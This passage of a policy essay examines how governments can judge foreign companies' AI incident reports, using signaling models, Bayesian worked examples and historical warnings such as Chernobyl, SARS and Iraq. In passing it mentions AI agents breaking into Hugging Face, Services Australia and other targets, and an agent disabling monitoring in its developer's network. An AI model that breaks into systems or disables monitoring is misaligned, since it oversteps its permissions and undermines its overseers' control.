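With most real reports, unlike cheap talk, the sender has some reason not to lie. An auditor might catch a false report, falsifying records takes work, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such deterrents to the same model. As they get stronger, for instance because the law sets penalties for false reports, the reports get closer to the truth. When they are moderate, nearly every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts accordingly. Officials used to inflated language will therefore underestimate an incident that a company describes plainly. Kartik also finds that reports bunch at the top of the scale. A bad incident and a catastrophic one may both get the highest rating, even though officials most need to distinguish between incidents at that end of the scale.

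Companies often rate incidents against their own internal standards, as OpenAI does when it decides whether a model is "critical". Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, studies senders who are worse off when they depart from a score that the receiver can't see. Even a small loss of this kind can, in theory, make reports almost fully revealing, although the senders have to inflate them more and more. But the score may be inaccurate, and senders who follow it strictly then pass its errors on to the receiver. Bertomeu also finds that if the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough, both prefer plain cheap talk to a combination of talk and scores. This suggests that a phone call may serve close allies quite well, though the model isn't about AI or governments.

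### Acts that a false sender could not afford

A sender can also back up its words with actions. In the classic example, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), able workers prove their ability by getting an education. According to LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009), the signal works because education is less burdensome for more productive workers.

An expensive act is convincing only if it would have been more expensive for a liar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to a company, and that it could promise a large payment to a foreign government if investigators find its account false. The promise costs a truthful company 4, mainly in legal fees and the risk that the investigators make a mistake. It costs a lying company 15, because they will probably find the lie. Only the truthful company makes the promise, so an official can learn something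 from it. If the promise cost 4 either way, both companies would make it and the official would learn nothing.

Governments face the same problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes a state that might resist an aggressor and can announce beforehand what it would fight for. If the aggressor believed such announcements, every state would make the one that best deterred the aggressor, whether or not the state meant to fight. The aggressor therefore ignores them all. Fearon allows for exceptions, such as states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation.

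Even a true warning can fail when its author gains from being believed. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant what it said, but German leaders knew it would have said the same if it were bluffing.

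*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs by paying up front, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. A company sinks costs by shutting down a profitable service while it investigates an incident, and ties its hands by publicly promising to release the full record by a certain date. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely, and they never bluff with either method. Fearon admits that the logic doesn't hold in all real cases. Quek's experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* give the general idea some support. All four kinds of costly signal made senders more credible when the costs were high, and one also worked when the costs were low.

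A costly act stops being good evidence when it also benefits the sender. Mobilizing troops is expensive, but it also improves a state's chances if war comes. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that this benefit makes bluffing possible again. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos has the same weakness. The company gave up sales, but Campus Cyber suspected that the publicity made up for them. Holding back a model also gives up fewer sales if the model is unimpressive, so the decision may have been cheaper for a company that was bluffing than for one telling the truth.

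The absence of a costly signal doesn't prove much either. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong state may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Likewise, a government that has caught a foreign AI agent in its network might stay silent to avoid revealing how it detected the agent.

### Admissions against interest

People tend to believe a statement that hurts the person making it, and the cheap-talk model helps explain why. In that model, a company's severity grade is more precise when it goes against the company's interest, such as "serious" from a company that gains from calm or "minor" from one that gains from alarm. A company that wants to look competent has little reason to invent a failure of its own, so when Anthropic said that its first search of test transcripts had missed a break-in, an official could accept that part of its account without seeing the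 transcripts.

But a company that admits its AI is dangerous may also be advertising how capable that AI is, as critics of OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement complained. The official can consider each claim in such a report separately and ask whether the company would rather not have made it. Admitting that it failed to notice the break-in for days did not help OpenAI's reputation, so that claim is easier to believe than the one about how skilled the agents were.

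An admission also loses some of its value if the facts were about to come out anyway. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The confirmation was still good evidence that the break-ins had happened, but it didn't show that Google would volunteer the next one. A company can also admit a small fault to win trust for a larger claim, so an official should believe the damaging statement without trusting the rest of the report more because of it.

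### Evidence that others can check

If the receiver can check a claim, the sender no longer needs to be trustworthy. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller knows buyers will reason this way, so he does best to print the true number.

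The same logic applies to a company that wants its incident to look small. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and officials at first assume that a silent company's incident is average, at 50. Every company with an incident below 50 then gains by proving it. The companies that stay silent now average 75, so those below 75 gain by doing the same, and so on until only those with the worst incidents are silent. By this reasoning, officials should treat silence as bad news.

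An official reading a company's incident report has to be careful about which news is bad for the company. If the company wants the threat to seem alarming, missing evidence should make the official think the threat is smaller. Security researchers reasoned this way when Anthropic accused a Chinese state group without publishing indicators of compromise. If the company wants to seem harmless, the same missing evidence should make the official think things are worse.

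The argument depends on three strong assumptions. Buyers have to know that the seller has counted the apples, but a company may not have finished searching its own logs. Disclosure also has to have almost no downside. Anthropic had a good reason to keep quiet about unpatched software flaws, and an official who assumed the worst would have punished it for being careful. Finally, the claim has to be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because "best" is too vague. "Our model is too dangerous to release" is untestable for the same reason, whereas investigators could check a claim that the agent logged in to a particular server at 3:14 on Tuesday.

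Grossman suggests that if checking quality directly would cost too much, sellers can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. The company's promise to pay if investigators find its account false is this kind of warranty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result as Grossman for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes anything missing is unfavorable, so the salesman reveals everything relevant. But Milgrom points out that this requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A government that receives 40 pages of authentic logs can confirm that each page is real and still not know whether there are 4,000 more.

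Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of items of information. The salesman shows the most favorable ones. The buyer expects this and allows for it, but still learns less than he would from the full set. Something similar happens when a company picks excerpts for a small government office that has a week to read them. Even if every excerpt is genuine, the selection can mislead an official who doesn't know how many others the company could have picked.

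### An invented example with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change an official's mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The official converts their initial probability that the claim is true into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

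The numbers in this example are invented. A foreign company tells an official that its AI agent broke into a hospital in the official's country without human help and could do the same to other hospitals. Before the warning, the official thought there was a 10% chance of an incident this serious, or odds of 1 to 9. Companies in this position would issue such a warning 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, because they like to look powerful. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds double to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

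An outside evaluator then examines the logs and agrees with the company. The hospital may also compare the company's account with its own server records.

| Evidence | Belief before | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues a warning | 10% | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| The evaluator sees selected logs and agrees | 18% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 25% |
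| The evaluator sees raw logs instead and agrees | 18% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 67% |
| The hospital's own records also match | 67% | 75% | 15% | 5 | 91% |

The evaluator is equally competent and honest in the second and third rows but sees different logs. If the company selects the logs, the evaluator would often agree with its claim even if the claim were false. Raw logs, the unedited machine records of what the agent did, would usually expose the problem. The evaluator's agreement therefore brings the official's confidence in the claim to 25% with selected logs and 67% with raw logs. These figures don't show how often real evaluators get raw logs.

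Raw logs are also valuable because they could have undermined the company's report. If the evaluator had read them and disagreed, the likelihood ratio would have been 10/90, or one ninth, and the official's belief would have dropped from 18% to about 2%.

The company's own warning matters little once the other evidence is in. An official who completely distrusted the company would give its warning a ratio of 1, which changes nothing, but would still reach 83% with the raw logs and the hospital's records. Starting beliefs matter more. An official who began at 1% would reach only 48% on the same evidence that took the first official to 91%. Two sensible governments can therefore read the same file and disagree, and the more suspicious one needs more evidence before it will act.

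A company can improve its ratio over time. If it became known for issuing false warnings only 20% of the time, its ratio would rise from 2 to 4, and its warning alone would raise the first official's estimate to 31%.

### When several sources are really one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error in another more likely. Milgrom makes this assumption explicitly for the salesman's data, but news about AI incidents often violates it. Suppose two newspapers, an allied government and a think tank repeat the company's warning. An official who gave all five sources, including the company, a ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 32 and arrive at 78%. The right answer is still 18%, because all five rest on the company's word.

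The official can test whether a second source is independent by asking what it would have said if the first had been wrong. A newspaper that copied the company's statement would have printed the same story. A second evaluator who received the same selected logs would probably have reached the same conclusion as the first. Suppose that, after the first evaluator endorses a claim, the second also endorses it 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The second opinion then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it should barely change the official's confidence in the claim, however distinguished the evaluator.

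The hospital's records are useful in the example because the hospital's own machines made them. If the hospital had only repeated what the company told it, the official should have stayed at 67%. The raw logs aren't fully independent of the company, since they come from its computers. If there is a real chance that the company altered them, the evaluator's ratio should be lower than 9.

It also helps if the sources have different interests. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a result by the economist Marco Battaglini that the receiver can learn the whole truth when an issue has several dimensions and more than one sender reports on it. If a competitor would gain from calling an incident trivial but says it was serious, its report is good evidence, provided it has seen evidence besides the original press release.

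### How much proof is enough?

An official doesn't have to be certain before acting. How much proof is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the harm that acting would have prevented if the alarm was true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. This simplifies to:

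p > F / (F + M)

Different actions have different thresholds, even for the same incident. Asking hospitals to change their passwords and look through their server records takes little work. If doing this for a false report causes 1 unit of harm and failing to do it for a true one causes 19, the threshold is 5%. The official in the example should have asked at 10%, before the company said anything, unless hospitals were already doing it. Disconnecting hospital systems from the internet for a few days would delay treatment. If the harms are 3 and 7, the threshold is 30%, which the evaluator's opinion meets only when it is based on raw logs rather than selected ones. Banning all of the company's models would hurt many people who depend on them, and might prevent little harm beyond what the milder steps had already prevented. If the harms are 19 and 1, the threshold is 95%, and even the full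 file isn't enough evidence to meet it.

These numbers are invented, like the others, and real officials will struggle to estimate M for a kind of incident that has never happened. But rough guesses still work well for comparing actions. "Do you believe the company?" is also a poor question to ask a minister, because an official can think a warning is probably false and still be right to take a precaution that would do little harm if it is.

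This should also affect how reporting parties write. A company needs much less proof to ask a foreign government only to check certain servers than to ask it to shut down a service, so it can request the check in the first notification and leave the full evidence for the incident report. Checking the servers also produces new evidence. If the hospitals in the example search their records at the start, the official will have the victims' account early and without the company's help.

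## What do earlier warnings about reactors, epidemics and wars show?

Long before AI, governments had to judge foreign warnings they couldn't fully check. The records of some of these cases are now public, so we can compare what the senders knew, what they told others and what the recipients did. In the first case, Chernobyl, the Soviet Union gave no warning, and its neighbors found out from their own instruments.

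### How Sweden detected Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, April 26, 1986. On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, over 1,000 kilometers away, went off as workers passed through. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and evacuated nonessential staff.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next few hours. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. It soon learned of high readings at a research center 200 kilometers down the coast, and then in Finland and Denmark, which a leak at Forsmark could hardly explain. Sweden's defense research institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its scientists could tell from the mix of radioactive substances in a Stockholm sample that a reactor had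 had an accident somewhere. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. they had ruled out every Swedish reactor and had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden.

Sweden's embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in their country. They denied it, and still confirmed nothing when the Swedes asked again that afternoon, according to the Kyiv Post. Christer Persson, a meteorologist who had traced the winds on his own initiative, told the newspaper that the denial made him doubt his calculation. He worried that he had caused a political crisis by mistake.

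The Soviet leadership discussed the accident that same day. In the National Security Archive's record, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), Mikhail Gorbachev wants a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador to Washington, says the Americans will notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wants wording that won't cause panic. Nobody in the record mentions the Swedish inquiries, so it is hard to tell how much they hastened the announcement. That evening the state news agency, Tass, issued what *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* called a "terse statement" saying there had been an accident and victims were getting aid. The next day, a Politburo group approved separate texts for the press, the leaders of capitalist countries and the leaders of socialist ones, according to the National Security Archive's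 *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986).

After this start, foreign governments disbelieved even accurate Soviet statements. An American memo in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) says the whole US intelligence community considered the Soviet figure of two deaths "preposterous". The analysts guessed that about 100 people had been near the reactor, but the night shift was small, and two people had died on the first day. But the Politburo had heard on April 28 that 130 people had radiation poisoning, so a correct count of the dead gave a poor idea of the harm. The Americans had little evidence of their own. Savranskaya (2020) reports in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that the CIA first learned of the accident from Sweden.

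### What the Soviet experts left out in Vienna

In August the Soviet Union gave a much fuller account at a five-day meeting of experts in Vienna, held by the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). So many people came that the organizers needed a second room with closed-circuit television, according to Gittus (1986), in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety praised a "frank and open presentation" in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

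The Soviet experts mainly blamed the operators, who they said had broken a series of rules during a test. They also admitted a design weakness that tended to make the reactor gain power suddenly when steam bubbles formed in the core. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explained this weakness just before the meeting. The admission was against the Soviet Union's interest because the country had more reactors of the same type.

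But they left out a second flaw, in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and are supposed to stop the reaction when dropped into the core. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. If operators had pulled the rods all the way out, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rods came down, which briefly increased the power there. An emergency shutdown could therefore make things worse. Soviet engineers had found the problem at Ignalina in 1983, and the reactor's chief designer had told the other plants. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986) records that the Politburo had also heard about "serious flaws in the design of the reactor" that day, seven weeks before Vienna, although the head of the investigation still named the operators' mistakes as the key cause.

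Foreign analysts worked out the missing part themselves. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) recounts that Soviet experts had provided data in Vienna on the control rod positions, the power level and its distribution in the core. When the analysts fed these data into their own models, some found it difficult to reproduce the timing of the power surge with steam bubbles alone. They looked for another mechanism and arrived at the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

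The 1992 report also withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, the Soviet account said they had broken a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, but no such ban existed. The advisory group had accepted this claim in 1986 without seeing the operating rules. Its experts could test the physics but not the claims about the rules, so errors about the rules lasted longer. An AI company that publishes exact times, settings and test conditions gives outsiders a chance to notice what it left out. If it only describes which policies its staff broke, outsiders would need to see the policies to check its account.

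### A treaty in five months, and the accident that produced none

The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) dates the decision to draft a treaty on early notification to May 21, less than four weeks after the explosion. States adopted the treaty in late September, and it took effect on October 27, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The drafters could build on earlier work. In 1982, experts convened by the agency had recommended work on emergency cooperation. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) already covered releases that cross borders, but they were voluntary, and the Soviet Union had not followed them.

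The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to "forthwith notify", directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect, and to give its time, place and nature. The state must then promptly send any information it has on the cause, the release, the weather and its own measurements, and add to this as the emergency develops. Each state keeps a contact point open around the clock. A state doesn't have to finish investigating before it notifies others, because the treaty requires only data "as then available" and allows an "assumed or established cause".

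But the duty applies only when radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and when the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. Reporting anything else is voluntary. A law journal note, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, soon recommended extending the treaty to all nuclear incidents. The treaty also gives nobody the power to inspect the site. An affected state can ask for more information, which the other state must provide "as far as is reasonably practicable".

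These limits mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106. French scientists traced it to the area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's nuclear corporation denied that any of its plants was responsible, and no state has ever claimed responsibility for the release. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so the treaty arguably didn't require a notification. Olivier Masson and colleagues later collected more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the Mayak reprocessing plant was the likely source. Europe got a convincing answer without Russia's help, but it took two years and was possible only because the material had drifted over European instruments.

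The usual contrast is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Very little radioactivity escaped, and none of it harmed another country. American officials shared their findings widely, and several governments sent observers. The US industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and in 1982 the IAEA began sending safety review teams to countries that invited them. But nobody negotiated a treaty, because no foreign government had suffered from the lack of one. Sharing lessons also didn't ensure that others used them. The IAEA concluded in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island before Chernobyl.

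### Who decides how serious a nuclear accident is?

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is a third product of this period. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that countries could tell the public consistently how serious an event was, according to the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, failures of the barriers inside a plant, and how many layers of protection were left. The last criterion allows them to rate near misses. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the event was rated level 3 even though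 nothing had leaked out of the plant.

The country where an event happens rates it, and this has caused disputes. On March 12, 2011, Japan's regulator provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at 4. Within three days, the head of the French nuclear regulator publicly called it a 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on March 18 and to 7 on April 12. The French estimate was closer to the final rating, partly because the explosions were on live television and radiation readings were available from outside the plant. Japan may have been slow for innocent reasons, since its officials had lost power and instruments at the site, but a foreign reader of the first rating couldn't have known that.

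The level 7 rating then put Fukushima in the same class as Chernobyl, although the Japanese authorities estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactivity. Many specialists objected that the scale couldn't separate the two. Kartik's model predicts similar bunching at the top when reports are inflated, but here it happened because the scale had no higher level, a problem that designers of AI severity scales could avoid. People also dispute lower ratings. When Forsmark lost part of its backup power in 2006, the Swedish authorities rated the event at level 2, but a former senior engineer at the plant's owner said only luck had prevented a meltdown. A foreign government that knew only the rating would not have known about this disagreement.

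### SARS and the 24-hour rule

Infections also cross borders, but a new disease can look like ordinary pneumonia at first, so other countries depend more on what local doctors report. Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002. International rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Rumors reached the World Health Organization (WHO) by email and through an online forum for disease specialists, and on February 11, 2003, China reported 305 cases and five deaths.

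In early April the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon, wrote to journalists that one Beijing hospital had 60. His account was easier to believe than the minister's because he had seen evidence that no foreign official could get and had much to lose by speaking. On April 20 the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the mayor.

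The WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005, and the rules took effect in 2007. The members had ordered the revision in 1995, so SARS sped up work already under way. Three of the regulations' articles deal with governments that would rather not report.

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations requires a country to notify the WHO of any event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The country must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Because the criteria include possible effects, a country may have to report an event before it causes harm, whereas the EU's definition of a serious AI incident requires that harm has already occurred.

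Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets the WHO use unofficial sources, such as news reports or doctors' messages, and keep the source's name confidential when it has good reason to. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must consult the country concerned and try to verify it. Other countries that find evidence of a risk outside their territory, such as an infected traveler, must tell the WHO within 24 hours.

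Under Article 10, a country must give a first reply to a verification request within 24 hours, along with whatever information it has. If the country turns down the WHO's offer of help and the risk is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments, but it can't send inspectors without the country's consent. The deadline makes it easy to see when a government has failed to answer.

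### How the rules worked in early 2020

On December 31, 2019, the WHO's China office found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO's system for scanning online sources also picked up a post about the outbreak on a disease forum. The WHO asked China for verification on January 1, and on January 3 China reported 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill. The WHO had therefore picked up the outbreak quickly under Article 9 of the International Health Regulations, but China's answer under Article 10 came a day or so late.

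The most useful evidence about the COVID-19 outbreak came on January 11, 2020, when a team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced it more than a week earlier. Once it was public, a laboratory in any country could build a test without having to trust Beijing, and on January 13 Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. Foreigners had no similar way to check whether the virus was spreading between people in Wuhan. On January 14 the WHO passed on the Chinese finding that there was "no clear evidence" of such spread. China confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

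When the WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, other countries already had cases of their own and everyone had the virus's genome. Most governments still did little. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that many had chosen to wait and see, and that February 2020 was a lost month. These governments misjudged how much damage waiting would do. Few denied that the virus was real, so disbelief explains little of the delay. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31, 2019. It had only rumors to go on, but they were enough to justify a measure that took so little effort.

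Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant and announced it at once. Britain restricted flights the same day, and other countries followed. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". A laboratory that expects this treatment has a reason to search less thoroughly for new variants. An AI developer that expects to be punished for reporting incidents has a similar reason not to search its old test transcripts.

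WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. The United States had proposed in 2022 that the WHO should no longer have to consult a country before acting on unofficial reports. The members kept the consultation requirement, and in July 2025 the United States rejected all the amendments.

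### A false warning about Iraq and a true one about Ukraine

Warnings about another state's weapons or plans are harder to check than warnings about a disease. On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He told the members, "These are not assertions," and presented intercepted conversations and satellite photographs as evidence.

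UN inspectors were working in Iraq and could check parts of the American case. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on February 14 that the movement of munitions at one site in Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. On March 7, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported that documents the United States had provided about alleged Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded anyway, with troops from Britain, Australia and Poland, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

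A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. It examined one of Powell's most vivid claims, that Iraq had biological weapons laboratories on trucks. Powell had cited four sources, but the commission found that virtually all of the information came from one, an Iraqi defector in Germany codenamed Curveball. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him themselves before the war, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. An ally who treated the four sources as independent would have been far too confident in the claim.

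France and Germany opposed the war, but their intelligence services also suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons. They disagreed with the war's supporters mostly about what to do, and wanted the inspections to continue. By the standard of the previous section, the threshold was low for more inspections but very high for an invasion.

In late 2021 the United States and Britain began to warn that Russia would invade Ukraine. They released a stream of intelligence, including an estimate that Russia was planning to use as many as 175,000 troops. Commercial satellites photographed the buildup and amateurs tracked military trains in online videos, so people could confirm the buildup without relying on Washington. The disagreement was over what Vladimir Putin intended to do with the troops, and the best evidence of his intentions stayed secret to protect sources.

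Several American allies misjudged whether Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that the Americans had been right, while his own services had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy.

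Iraq was part of the reason for the doubt. On February 3, 2022, a State Department spokesman said Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, the spokesman replied in effect that his statement was the evidence, and Lee said he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But the French mistake had less to do with doubts about American honesty. French analysts argued reasonably, and correctly, that an invasion would be foolish, but they relied too much on Putin seeing it the same way.

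Two features of the 2022 warnings should have made them more credible. President Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, so he had less to gain from a false alarm than Washington did in 2003, when it wanted a war and presented evidence that supported one. The 2022 warnings were also specific enough to embarrass the officials who gave them if they proved wrong. On February 17, Secretary of State Antony Blinken described to the Security Council the steps he expected Russia to take, and said he would gladly accept criticism if no invasion came. However, if the warnings had persuaded Putin not to invade, they would have looked like another false alarm.

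The allies could act without agreeing first. Over the winter, the EU and the United States prepared sanctions together without committing to use them, and were able to impose them within days of the invasion. Supplying weapons was more controversial. In January, Britain flew anti-tank missiles to Ukraine, while Germany offered 5,000 helmets.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that a messenger with a bad record can still be persuasive if others can check the evidence. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, had shown the world a photograph of a supposedly Cuban plane flown by defectors. It was a CIA plane in disguise, but nobody had told him. Eighteen months later he showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. When the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, brought up the earlier fake, Stevenson answered that the United States could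 direct a UN team to the right places if Cuba let one in.

### What would a foreign country see of an AI incident?

Some AI incidents leave traces abroad. Hugging Face detected its own break-in days before it learned whose agents were responsible, much as staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant measured fallout before they knew which reactor it came from. The Swedes could tell from the mix of isotopes that the source was a reactor, and they could calculate the path the air had followed. An AI incident can be harder to trace, because an agent may use stolen logins and rented servers in a third country, and its victim, like the Philadelphia police, may not realize that an AI was involved.

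A dangerous ability that shows up only in a test leaves no trace anywhere else, and neither does an agent that disables monitoring inside its developer's own network. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities can't see into, and that both companies and governments have strong reasons to keep it that way. It suggests that third parties could use AI systems' public interfaces to monitor their behavior, as financial regulators watch markets for odd patterns, but concedes that this isn't sufficient. Such monitoring would reveal nothing about a model that has no public interface yet.

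For incidents like these, a foreign government is in a position more like that of the allies in 2003 and 2022 than Sweden's, because it sees only what the sender chooses to show. With AI, unlike with a secret war plan, a tester can sometimes repeat the experiment. If a company says that its model can break into a certain kind of network, a trusted laboratory abroad could test the claim by running the same model on a similar network. Access to the model would serve the same purpose as the coronavirus genome, which allowed a Thai laboratory to test a Chinese report. A repeat run can confirm that the model has an ability, but establishing what it did on a particular night in July requires the original records, because the same model may behave differently the next time.

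### Do warning events lead to agreements?

Some people argue, based on cases like the ones above, that frightening incidents lead to international agreements only when the groundwork is already there. By groundwork they usually mean an established institution, clear evidence of who or what caused the event, and harm that several countries share. Some add favorable politics and a ready solution. Many people who work on AI governance are less cautious and expect that a frightening incident will finally bring governments together.

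Chatham House supports the point about groundwork, finding that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft had been ready for years before it was politically possible to adopt it. The institute recommends writing agreements for AI emergencies now and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement, for later. It also warns that disputes over attribution can themselves do damage, as those over the origin of COVID-19 did.

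Chernobyl fits the argument well. The Soviet Union was a member of the IAEA, the fallout had an obvious source, and much of Europe had to test its milk for radioactive contamination. The IAEA also existed at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, which had a clear cause but did not harm other countries.

Other cases fit less well. Fukushima had all three to some degree, since radioactive material reached the Pacific and other countries, yet governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan, perhaps because they felt the existing treaties were enough. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but the WHO's members amended the health regulations and, in May 2025, adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks and without the United States. Unclear attribution therefore slowed the agreement but didn't prevent it. The Cuban crisis lacked the shared harm, since it ended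 without a nuclear exchange, but within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline and, with Britain, a partial ban on nuclear tests. The two countries already jointly chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva, which was discussing draft test bans before the crisis, and their representatives signed the hotline agreement there. With that groundwork in place, fear of a shared disaster seems to have been enough for them to reach agreement.

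"Only where" is therefore too strong. The cases are few, and researchers picked them because they were famous. The condition about favorable politics is also nearly circular, because the best evidence for it is usually that the governments signed something. The weaker claim that groundwork makes agreement faster and more likely has better support. SARS sped up a revision that had already been under way for eight years, and a predecessor to the Chernobyl treaty was published 15 months before the explosion.

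Governments have less to build on for AI. National AI security institutes have a network for testing models together, but there is no body like the IAEA, where rivals are already members and a secretariat can draft a treaty. Attribution is often unclear at first, and many of the incidents of 2026 did little harm outside the companies involved. A serious accident could cause much wider harm overnight. Governments couldn't produce a list of contact points, a form for the first message and an agreed definition that quickly, but they could write all three in advance.

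## What went wrong when OpenAI reported a breach to Australia?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance program. OpenAI told the agency in September by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. On November 23, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament. The documents are a rare, almost hour-by-hour record of how a company's report moved through a foreign government.

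### From the break-in to the announcement

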